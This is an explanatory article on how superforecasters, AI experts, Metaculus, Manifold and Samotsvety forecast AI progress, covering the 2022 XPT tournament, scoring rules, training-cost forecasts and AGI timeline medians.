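# How superforecasters and forecasting platforms differ from AI experts on AI progress

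## Who the forecasters are, and how their forecasts are made and scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asked superforecasters and experts on artificial intelligence (AI) how fast AI would advance. Superforecasters are people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, which mostly covered short-range geopolitical questions. They expected slower progress than the experts, and both groups underestimated AI's later test results.

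That exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Since 2025 FRI has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey in which most of the gap has closed. Other forecasts in the debate come from forecasting platforms, websites where many users forecast the same questions, and from a small team called Samotsvety. These sources can use very different procedures to arrive at the same probability, such as 25%.

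### The superforecasters and their record

Tetlock's work on tournaments grew out of a study of experts. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported on about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on matters such as wars between states and the growth of emerging markets. The specialists were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) caution that the study had no public winners or losers, and that the specialists, who took part anonymously, had little incentive to do their best.

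In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a forecasting contest. Research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions that the intelligence community chose, such as the price of Brent crude, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. Most questions were about events more than a month but less than a year away, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Of its best pooled daily forecasts, 86.2% were on the correct side of 50%.

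Each year the project took the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them into elite teams. Tetlock and colleagues found that the superforecasters' accuracy did not fall back toward the average from one year to the next, although some of the experts the project consulted had expected it to, as happens with people who win by luck. In the second year, the elite teams beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth year. Since then, the company Good Judgment Inc. has also added the most accurate users of its public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, to the pool of superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most superforecasters still come from the original tournament.

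Superforecasters have a strong record, but part of it is due to how the project was run. They worked in teams and under a flattering title, and Tetlock and colleagues had not yet tested how well they would have done without the title. Recruitment, training and teamwork each accounted for an advantage of roughly 10%, while the method of pooling forecasts, which pushes an averaged probability further away from 50%, added another 35%. A lone superforecaster's forecast therefore deserves less confidence than the project's results suggest.

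It is less clear whether the skill carries over to technology decades ahead. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of AI forecasts by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that superforecasters earned their standing on near-term current events, and that success there may not generalise to long-term, radically novel ones. A forecaster asked whether a president will lose power this year can use a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and will get the answer soon enough to learn from it, but neither is true of a question about a machine without precedent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, expect accuracy to fall as the horizon lengthens, and suspect that the most useful people will be "short-range belief updaters" rather than visionaries. Superforecasters may still be the better guides at long range, but nobody has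 had the decades needed to check.

### Who counts as an AI expert

A domain expert is someone chosen for knowledge of a field rather than for a forecasting record. In AI, the term covers groups with quite different knowledge and interests.

Most surveys before LEAP wrote to researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. These researchers know the technical work firsthand, but the surveys rarely paid for accuracy, and the sample depends on who replies. Murphy and colleagues note that respondents to a 2018 survey by Grace and colleagues had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who did not reply, and that both traits were associated with more optimistic views about when human-level machine intelligence would arrive.

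LEAP's panel of 339 experts includes computer scientists, economists who study AI, staff of AI companies, and policy researchers. FRI's full lists for these four groups had 4,013 people, of whom 280 completed at least one survey. Among industry staff, only 57 of 1,640 did. The panel also includes people recommended by other invitees and honorees from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. FRI reweights the answers to correct for uneven response, which did not change the headline results. An economist on the panel may know little about how engineers train a model, though a question about how many working hours AI will assist is arguably closer to economics than to computer science.

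The heads of AI companies are a separate group from other AI experts. They see unreleased systems that outsiders can't, but they also have investors and recruits to impress. They usually make their predictions in essays and interviews, without resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how a forecasting question is settled. The median LEAP expert expects much slower progress than company heads do, so a headline about what "AI experts" believe can mean opposite things depending on which group it refers to.

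LEAP ties part of its participants' pay to accuracy, whereas many earlier surveys paid participants the same whatever they answered. In LEAP's first three rounds, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public.

### How many opinions become one number

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and forecast. On a yes-or-no question, users enter a probability. On a question about when something will happen, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), they spread probability over a range of dates. Each AGI question has its own definition of AGI. Metaculus takes a weighted median of each person's latest forecast, giving newer forecasts more weight, and calls the result the Community Prediction.

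The weight of the *n*th forecast, counting from the oldest, is proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 19 times as much as the fiftieth, and the ten newest together account for more than two fifths of the total weight. A few users reacting to a striking AI release can shift the published figure even if most of the others haven't revisited the question.

Metaculus's aggregate forecast can also change when people leave. By default, the site withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it, so a forecast on a question open for twenty years lasts two years. In an example from Metaculus that ignores weights, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the median is 60%. When the user at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. Forecasts from bots do not count toward the aggregate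 unless a viewer chooses to include them.

Metaculus users stake no money. *Less Noise, More Truth*, published by Metaculus, lists their rewards as places on annual leaderboards, medals, cash prizes in some tournaments, and the satisfaction of being right. Users choose which questions to forecast, so people with a strong interest in AI are probably overrepresented on AGI questions.

Manifold produces its probabilities through a market. Users trade in mana, a play currency that Manifold does not exchange for cash, and each new user receives 1,000. A YES share pays 1 mana if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 60% and can buy a share for 0.50 expects to gain 0.10 on each, and the buying pushes up the price. Once the price reaches 0.60, that trader has no reason to buy more, which is why users read a price of 0.60 as a probability of 60%. Manifold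 fills orders first from other users' offers to trade at a set price, then through an automated market maker, a program that quotes prices from a pool of mana. If the pool is small, one large bet can swing the probability.

Each Metaculus user gets one forecast, whereas one rich or confident Manifold trader can influence the price as much as many poor or hesitant ones. A trader who corrects a wrong price on a Manifold question about 2040 may have to wait until 2040 for the payout, with their mana tied up until then, though Manifold eases this by lending users mana against their open positions. The creator of a Manifold market also decides its outcome, using their own judgement if they like, and moderators overrule them only in exceptional cases. On Metaculus, only administrators settle questions.

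Manifold's traders overlap with the AI experts. In a March 2025 investor update, Manifold reported that a significant fraction of its active users came from firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as from finance. The same update announced the end of an experiment with cash sweepstakes, which leaves traders competing mostly for prestige.

Samotsvety is a handful of forecasters, some of them also superforecasters, with an outstanding record in CSET-Foretell, a forecasting tournament later renamed INFER. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives its 2021 score as −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up (lower is better). For its AI forecasts, the team polls its members. One member sent the others a survey, and Samotsvety (2022) published the aggregates. Before the next round, the group discussed a report on AI timelines section by section over a few weekly meetings, though members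 short of time may only have skimmed it. Samotsvety (2023) also warns that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part.

With so few people, the choice of average can halve the group's forecast. If three members answer 1%, 10% and 50%, the ordinary mean is about 20%. Many forecasters prefer to convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), take the geometric mean of the odds and convert the result back to a probability, which gives about 9%.

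### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some publications use a different scale, so scores from different sources may not be directly comparable. For example, Kokotajlo gives 0.53 as the score for random guessing in the IARPA tournament.

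The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so here higher is better. Take two forecasters, A at 10% and B at 25%:

| | Brier score of A | Brier score of B | Log score of A | Log score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.81 | 0.5625 | −2.30 | −1.39 |
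| It does not happen | 0.01 | 0.0625 | −0.11 | −0.29 |

B scores better on both measures if the event happens, and A scores better if it doesn't, but neither result settles who is the better forecaster. Suppose the true chance was exactly 10%. A's forecast was then right, but B would still score better one time in ten. On average, A's Brier score would be 0.09 and B's 0.1125, a difference small enough for luck to hide. It would take about 64 independent questions of this kind before the expected gap reached twice its standard error. Questions about AI are seldom independent. Ten surprises in one good year for AI may be closer to one independent surprise than to ten, because one unexpected advance can raise results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which AI systems are scored) at the same time.

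Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a plausible rule that is not proper, in which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the correct answer. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average under that rule, while a dishonest 5% scores 0.80. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

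The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge for forecasts near certainty. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the logarithmic score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it does not, whereas the Brier penalty for a confident mistake never exceeds 1. Metaculus bases its own scores on the logarithmic score. One of them, the Peer score, is the average difference between a user's logarithmic score and those of all other users on the same question, so it rewards beating the other users and sums to zero across all users.

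### When the answer comes too late

Scoring rules don't help with questions about 2100, because most of the forecasters will be dead by then. Neither their payment nor their reputation can depend on the outcome, and they get no feedback to learn from. Karger and colleagues cite earlier work by Tetlock in which forecasters who faced delayed feedback made stronger, more theory-driven predictions.

They propose reciprocal scoring as a remedy. Organisers randomly assign proven forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. This lets organisers score predictions within days, even on a question such as the chance of an engineered pandemic within 25 years. If the other team's median is 6%, a prediction of 10% has a squared error of 0.0016, and a prediction of 30% has a squared error of 0.0576.

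The method rests on an argument from game theory. If forecasters cannot confer with the other team but believe its members are careful and well informed, they can best predict that team's answer by working out a careful answer themselves. Honest effort is then an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it. Other equilibria appear unless the rules prevent collusion and lazy shortcuts. Karger and colleagues report from an earlier study that forecasters predicting each other were often as accurate as forecasters predicting the event itself. That study used short-range questions, and they concede that nobody knows how quickly the link between the two kinds of prediction weakens over longer periods.

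Karger and colleagues also concede that agreement between teams does not guarantee truth, since both may share a misconception. A specialist who knows something the others have missed has an incentive to ignore it, because the reward goes to whoever best predicts the others' answers. Karger and colleagues would therefore ask forecasters for their own estimates as well as their predictions of the other team's. When superforecasters and AI experts disagree, reciprocal scoring can measure how well each group understands the other, but it cannot establish whose forecasts for 2100 are right.

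Karger and colleagues also suggest looking for early events that bear on the distant one. In an invented example, they ask whether AI will score above 70% on a programming benchmark by 2030, whether world economic growth will exceed 15% a year by 2045, and whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Their hypothetical forecaster puts the chance of such growth at 45% if AI passes the benchmark and 10% if it does not, so the benchmark result would change the growth forecast. The 2030 forecast can be scored in time to be useful, but how much its result should change the 2070 forecast remains a matter of judgement.

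## The 2022 tournament, and why superforecasters expected slower progress

The XPT ran from June to 31 October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. FRI recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts and asked them about threats to humanity this century from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. Many of the 59 questions had deadlines in 2024, 2030 or 2050, so FRI could begin scoring the forecasts within a few years.

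### How the tournament worked

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, which FRI later combined into mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, each team read a summary of another team's reasoning, and its members made their final forecasts.

FRI rewarded accuracy under an ordinary scoring rule on questions due by 2030, and used reciprocal scoring for later ones. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also describes bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other participants' forecasts well. An expert could therefore earn money by explaining something the superforecasters had missed.

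Most of the 80 experts specialised in biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or the general study of existential risk rather than in AI. Everyone had to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction, and 27 AI specialists did so, but only five to nine of them answered each question about when advanced AI would arrive. One superforecaster who took part later wrote that they had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. The experts' forecasts are therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed in 2022.

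### When they expected advanced AI

One question was in what year developers would train, test and make public a single AI system that met four requirements. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as an AI, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of at most 100 hours of play. Another question was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. If he had not made his view clear, a panel of experts would judge what he would say.

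Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a report written with FRI, gives these medians:

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that year | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

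The groups disagreed far more about the next few decades than about the century as a whole. The contrast between 1% and 9% for 2030 is less reliable than it looks, because only five AI specialists answered the Bostrom question, and one changed answer could have moved their median a long way. The 14-year gap on advanced AI is somewhat better supported, since it is based on answers from nine AI specialists and more than 30 superforecasters.

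Over the four months, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while that of the AI specialists' dates rose by 35%. The superforecasters may have converged because they learnt from one another or merely because they deferred to one another, and the narrowing would look the same in either case.

On the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI specialists' was 3%.

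### The arguments for later dates, and the replies

Each team summarized its members' main arguments. The final teams included both superforecasters and experts, so the summaries don't neatly separate the arguments by group. Still, the arguments for later dates fit the superforecasters' forecasts, and the replies to those arguments fit the experts' forecasts.

Much of the case for later dates came from history. In AI's roughly 75 years as a field, many confident predictions had failed, including some by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and a base rate drawn from that record gave forecasters reason to discount new ones. Participants who expected AI sooner answered that machine learning had lately been reaching milestones ahead of forecasts, and that Metaculus's date for a weak form of AGI had moved six years closer during 2022. Recent progress proved the better guide to benchmark scores. FRI's *What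 did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both superforecasters and experts had predicted scores that were too low, with superforecasters further off.

Several teams doubted that scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) would be enough. Earlier AI methods had also advanced quickly and then stalled, and growth that will eventually level off can look exponential at first. If progress requires a new breakthrough, nobody can say when it will come. Supporters of the "scaling hypothesis" replied that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthrough. One team added that even if the obstacles were real, there could still be a fair chance of success within the century, though this argument does much more to support AGI by 2100 than by 2030.

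The advanced-AI question also required one system to have four abilities. Forecasters who expected AI to pass each test separately could still expect a single system to pass them all much later, and some doubted that any laboratory would bother to teach its best system an old Atari game. They also cited driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken perhaps a tenth of the work. The counterargument relied on Gato, a 2022 system from Google's DeepMind that used one network for many different tasks. Gato made it plausible that a single system could be general, but not that it could soon be good enough at everything.

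Some forecasters expected AI developers to run short of training data, since most human behaviour has never been digitised and good text is limited. Others suggested that developers could turn to video, which is much more plentiful. Wars, recessions, new laws or a global catastrophe might interrupt AI development, though a war could equally speed it up by starting an arms race.

Sceptics also noted that the internet had raised economic growth by less than its enthusiasts predicted. Firms may take a long time to reorganise around a new technology, however capable it is. The comparison is weaker if AI can replace human labour outright, which the internet could not do. Slow adoption is relevant to forecasts of AI's economic effects, where the superforecasters' numbers were lowest, but it is no reason to expect a late date for a system that passes a Turing test.

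Forecasters who expected slower progress also argued that chip prices had been falling more slowly since about 2010, that manufacturers were approaching physical limits, and that a war over Taiwan could cut the supply of chips. They thought that if spending on AI kept multiplying, it would soon exceed the budgets of the largest companies. Forecasters on the other side expected rich companies to compete, governments to launch projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and new technologies such as optical computing to make computation cheaper. The disagreement about spending, unlike most of the dispute, was tested early.

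### The cost of the largest training run

FRI asked how much the computing for the most expensive AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. For 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the median for all experts was $60 million. For 2030, both groups' final forecasts were roughly $100 million to $180 million, according to *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya Cotra and Piper, 2023). Cotra, who made grants at Open Philanthropy, thought these figures were far too low and expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025.

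Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Cotra and Piper's article, pointed out that the experts' forecasts started far above the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, while the superforecasters' rose only a little. One participant reported that the AI specialists' median forecast fell from $10 billion to $180 million.

The arguments that persuaded them looked reasonable in 2022. Training costs seemed to have stayed near $10 million for several years, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost only about $4.6 million. Meta and Google were cutting costs. DeepMind had recently found that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, so some forecasters expected models to become smaller and cheaper to train. One team suspected that companies had been spending partly for status and would soon stop.

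The forecasts depended on method as much as on facts. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, forecasters who gave low figures multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Those who gave high figures asked how much a company or government could afford if AI looked valuable enough, and assumed that spending would climb quickly towards that amount.

The low figures proved wrong almost at once. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in August 2022. Hadshar observes in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that, if that is right, the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024 was already too low when they submitted it. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models, although that sum covers several runs. Poleg's chart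 of Epoch AI's data in *The price of the frontier* shows that the cost of the most expensive single run had reached hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026, about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

Costs therefore passed the 2030 forecasts about four years early. Another tenfold rise by 2030 would bring the cost into the billions, much closer to the AI specialists' initial forecast of $10 billion than to their final forecast of $180 million. Discussion with the superforecasters made the specialists' forecast worse. Cotra's forecast was too high, since Poleg's chart shows that no run had yet cost $1 billion by mid-2026, but her error was much smaller.

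The superforecasters were wrong mainly about how fast spending would grow. Their figures imply growth of 6.4% to 11% a year, or doubling every seven to eleven years. Epoch AI, working from the historical trend, used a range of 34% to 91% a year, or doubling about every one to two and a half years. One team had cited a calculation that the fastest trend then known would lead to a $200 billion experiment by 2023 or 2024, and it was right that this could not happen. But most forecasters assumed that growth would nearly stop, when it could have slowed and still been very fast.

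### Did the superforecasters' forecasts fit together?

Cotra had published a model in 2020 for estimating when transformative AI might arrive, by which she meant software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She began with the amount of computation needed to train such a system using the methods of 2020. Her estimates came from comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, or the total performed over the course of evolution. She then projected how much computation a developer could afford:

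affordable computation = money spent on the run × computation per dollar

Better algorithms reduce the amount of computing power required. The model estimates the probability that the required amount will be affordable by a given year.

Several XPT questions matched parts of this model. Hadshar replaced Cotra's assumptions with the superforecasters' medians and kept her estimate of the computation required, which the XPT had not asked about:

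| | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation required | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the computation is affordable by 2050 | about 46% | about 20% |

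The doubling time for spending made the most difference. Over 25 years, a sum that doubles every 2.5 years grows about a thousandfold, while one that doubles every 8.4 years grows about eightfold. Cotra caps spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, but a wide gap remains.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a probability of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070. But when FRI surveyed participants after the tournament, the median superforecaster put the probability at 3.75%. The median among all experts was 16%.

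Part of the gap comes from definitions. In FRI's survey, AI counted as transformative only if world GDP in some year exceeded the highest earlier figure by more than 15%. The superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They evidently thought such AI could exist for years without causing explosive growth, which fits the argument about slow adoption.

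Cotra's model also estimates whether developers can afford the computation, not whether they succeed in building the system. A forecaster who doubts that scaling is enough can accept a 35% chance that the computation becomes affordable and still think transformative AI is unlikely. Accepting both 35% and 3.75% means thinking there is only about a one in nine chance that transformative AI follows by 2070 once the computation is affordable (0.0375 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.11), leaving aside any route that needs less computation. That is a strong view about the limits of deep learning, though some of the teams' written arguments tend towards it. Forecasters may also have thought Cotra underestimated the required computation, and her results are very sensitive to that estimate.

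Some of the gap probably comes from inconsistent answers. The same survey asked for the chance of growth above 15% in any year up to 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3%, lower than their 3.75% for the same event by 2070, even though a later deadline cannot make an event less likely. The experts' answers were more inconsistent, at 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070. Unlike the tournament, the survey offered no payment for accuracy and involved no discussion, so the 3.75% deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

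Correcting the model's inputs on prices and spending would widen the gap by pushing its answer above 35%. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of how much computation a dollar could buy was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024. Five of the eight forecasters in one team had relied on outdated price data and predicted chips worse than those already on sale.

A second model, Epoch AI's Direct Approach, gives a similar result. It estimates the required computation from how AI performance has improved with scale, without comparisons to biology. With its standard inputs, the median year for transformative AI was 2036. Hadshar obtained 2052 with the XPT experts' inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Slower growth in spending and slower algorithmic progress can therefore explain a delay of about three decades, but not a probability below 4% by 2070. To give a probability that low,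 the superforecasters must have rejected the models themselves or given little thought to whether their answers were consistent with each other.

### Why neither side moved the other

After four months of discussion, neither side had much changed the other's views on the long-range risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners, who revise their probabilities as they hear new evidence. It is easier to understand if people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely when the results would come too late to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how high others' long-range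 forecasts would be.

The first of these findings can be explained without bias. Someone could largely agree with the sceptics about how AI will develop until 2030 and still think that the danger comes later. Misjudging what other people think is harder to explain this way. Either way, events are unlikely to settle the disagreement soon, because the two camps agree about the next few years.

The tournament's format made it harder for experts to persuade superforecasters. In the comments on FRI's announcement, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the details of the original forecast were no longer fresh, and that most teammates were anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comments left at different times were adequate for such complicated subjects and had wanted live calls. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with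 19% of the superforecasters, so the mixed teams lost many of the people who were supposed to persuade the others. A superforecaster who took the danger of AI seriously recalled that many others saw the recent advances as another round of hype, and could not get them to look closely enough to see why that might be wrong. With 59 questions to answer, participants could also give little attention to each.

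The experts did yield on the cost of training runs, so stubbornness cannot be the only explanation. They may have deferred to people with better forecasting records or been outnumbered, but it is hard to tell because so few AI specialists answered. Reviewers for The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, wanted the XPT paper to include more statistical measures and tests. The Unjournal's comparison, made with the AI model Claude, indicates that the journal version did not add them.

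FRI later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The worried group were all experts, and the sceptical group were mainly superforecasters. FRI had them look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. The XPT had asked plenty of questions with early deadlines, but the two camps expected different answers on only a few of them.

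## When AGI will arrive: Metaculus, Manifold, Samotsvety and the expert panel

The XPT's superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060 and its experts in 2046, with both groups using the same list of requirements. Since 2020, other groups have forecast when AGI will arrive using their own requirements. Their dates range from 2026 to the second half of the century, partly because the groups disagree and partly because they answered different questions.

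### Metaculus's two questions

A user named Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus for the date of a single AI system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win silver in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret
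- match the 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play and explore all 24 rooms.

The system must also be unified, so four separate programs packaged together would not count. It should, for instance, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem.

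The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has more demanding criteria. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to identify it as a machine and can send images and audio as well as text. With a suitable robot body, it must assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. It must average 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, and score at least 75% in each subject. It must also solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt.

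A public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers can settle either question. If people dispute the answer to the weaker question, its author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. Under the rules, which Our World in Data (2023) reprinted, the answer is the day someone first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the judges only recognise it later. The correct date could therefore already have passed.

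Neither question had resolved when Metaculus last showed the medians below. Some of the earlier figures come from Hadshar, Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) and Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | not yet asked |
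| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| 22 February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| July–October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Before ChatGPT was released, the median date for weakly general AI had already moved more than 20 years earlier. Since 2023 it has mostly stayed about two years ahead of the present. Two former medians, 18 October 2025 (recorded in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*) and January 2026, have already passed. One missed median is little evidence of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated forecaster's median is too early half the time.

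The Atari game is the most likely reason for the delay. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. However, the question requires one model to meet all the conditions. Some XPT forecasters had doubted that any laboratory would bother to teach its best system an old game, and they have been right so far. The date now depends partly on whether anyone runs the test.

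The median for general AI moved three years later during 2025, then most of the way back in 2026. Forecasters also became more certain, with the middle half of their probability narrowing from 2028–2045 in October 2025 to 2028–2036 a year later. Some of this movement may reflect new participants, since the number of forecasters grew from about 1,500 in February 2025 to 1,900. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, but assembling a model car remains a separate obstacle because it takes more than mathematical ability.

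### Manifold's markets

Manifold's main AGI market, *AGI When?*, resolves to the year in which an AI exists that could pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. Its description refers traders to an older Metaculus question and a bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor for details, and labels the criteria a draft. One trader cited an experiment in which people picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Others replied that those conversations lasted five minutes, while the market's test is meant to involve hours of questioning.

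Manifold's expected year for AGI rose from 2031 in April 2025 to 2032 that December, 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 by 9 May. These years are means, so a small chance of a very late date can push them later. When the mean was 2031, one trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, so the median was 2029 at the latest.

The market also counts every year after 2048 as 2049, so traders must have put most of their probability on that last option for the mean to reach 2046. If the rest averaged 2034, the last option would need about 80%. News about AI is an unlikely cause, because Metaculus's median for general AI moved to an earlier date during 2026. Traders may have come to doubt that anyone will ever hold such a test, or a few large bets may have moved the price. Either way, the May figure is weak evidence of when AI will match people.

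Manifold has a small market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, that copies Metaculus's general AI question word for word. In April 2026 its expected year was 2036, compared with Metaculus's median of April 2033 two months earlier. The market has only 23 traders. It also allows dates up to 2100, so its mean would fall later than its median even if both sites' users believed the same thing.

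A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, apparently a founder of Manifold, conceded that long waits for a payoff also distort prices. Suppose a share in "2049 or later" costs 0.80 and a trader is sure it should cost 0.90. Buying it in 2026 brings an expected gain of 12.5% over 23 years, or about 0.5% a year, and almost any other bet pays better. A correct bet on 2028 pays within two years, so impatience should favour early dates, which makes 2046 even harder to take at face value. Play money also lets traders bet on a whim without risking real money. One trader bet on a later year because an advertisement for Microsoft's Copilot had not shown a use for AI.

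Some markets have no settled definition of AGI. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and a series of similar markets deleted their account, leaving a moderator to work out the criteria afterwards. The moderator, who disclosed heavy bets against AGI arriving soon, was choosing between a demanding Turing test and an AI that could replace a remote worker. They leaned towards the Turing test, even though they thought it was easier to pass and therefore worse for their own bets. By then, people had been trading for some time without knowing what would count as AGI.

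### Samotsvety's earlier dates

In 2022, while the XPT was still running, 11 members of Samotsvety put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32% and by 2100 at 73%. AGI here meant AI that changes the world as profoundly as cheap, full substitutes for human labour would. The organiser dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Individual answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%.

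FRI used nearly the same definition as Samotsvety in its survey after the XPT, and the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Samotsvety's members gave it more than twice that chance of arriving by a date almost 30 years earlier, so wording cannot account for the difference.

On 21 January 2023, eight Samotsvety members forecast again. This time AGI meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% for knowledge who could consult experts. At least half the judges had to find the AI more human than at least a third of the human participants, though members could follow the spirit of the definition. Samotsvety reported average probabilities of AGI of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The members' median years for AGI averaged 2041. Six of the medians were between 2034 and 2039, and the other two were 2050 and 2060.

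Samotsvety described its earlier figures as "a bit lower", which understates the change from 32% by late 2042 to about the same probability by 2030. Some of that change must come from the new definition, since an AI could pass a Turing test without transforming the economy. The members cited more time to think, hands-on use of new AI systems, and Microsoft's talks about investing billions more in OpenAI.

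Samotsvety's members also mentioned relying less on base rates such as Laplace's law. Instead, they tried to imagine AI progress year by year, including the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. Laplace's law estimates the chance of something that has never happened from the number of times it could have happened. After *n* years without success, the chance of success within the next *k* years is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1). Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, there had been 67 years without AGI by the end of 2022. This gives a chance of 8/76, or about 11%, by 2030 and 28/96, or 29%, by 2050. The XPT superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 for AGI that Nick Bostrom would recognise, which is much closer to 29% than Samotsvety's 63% is.

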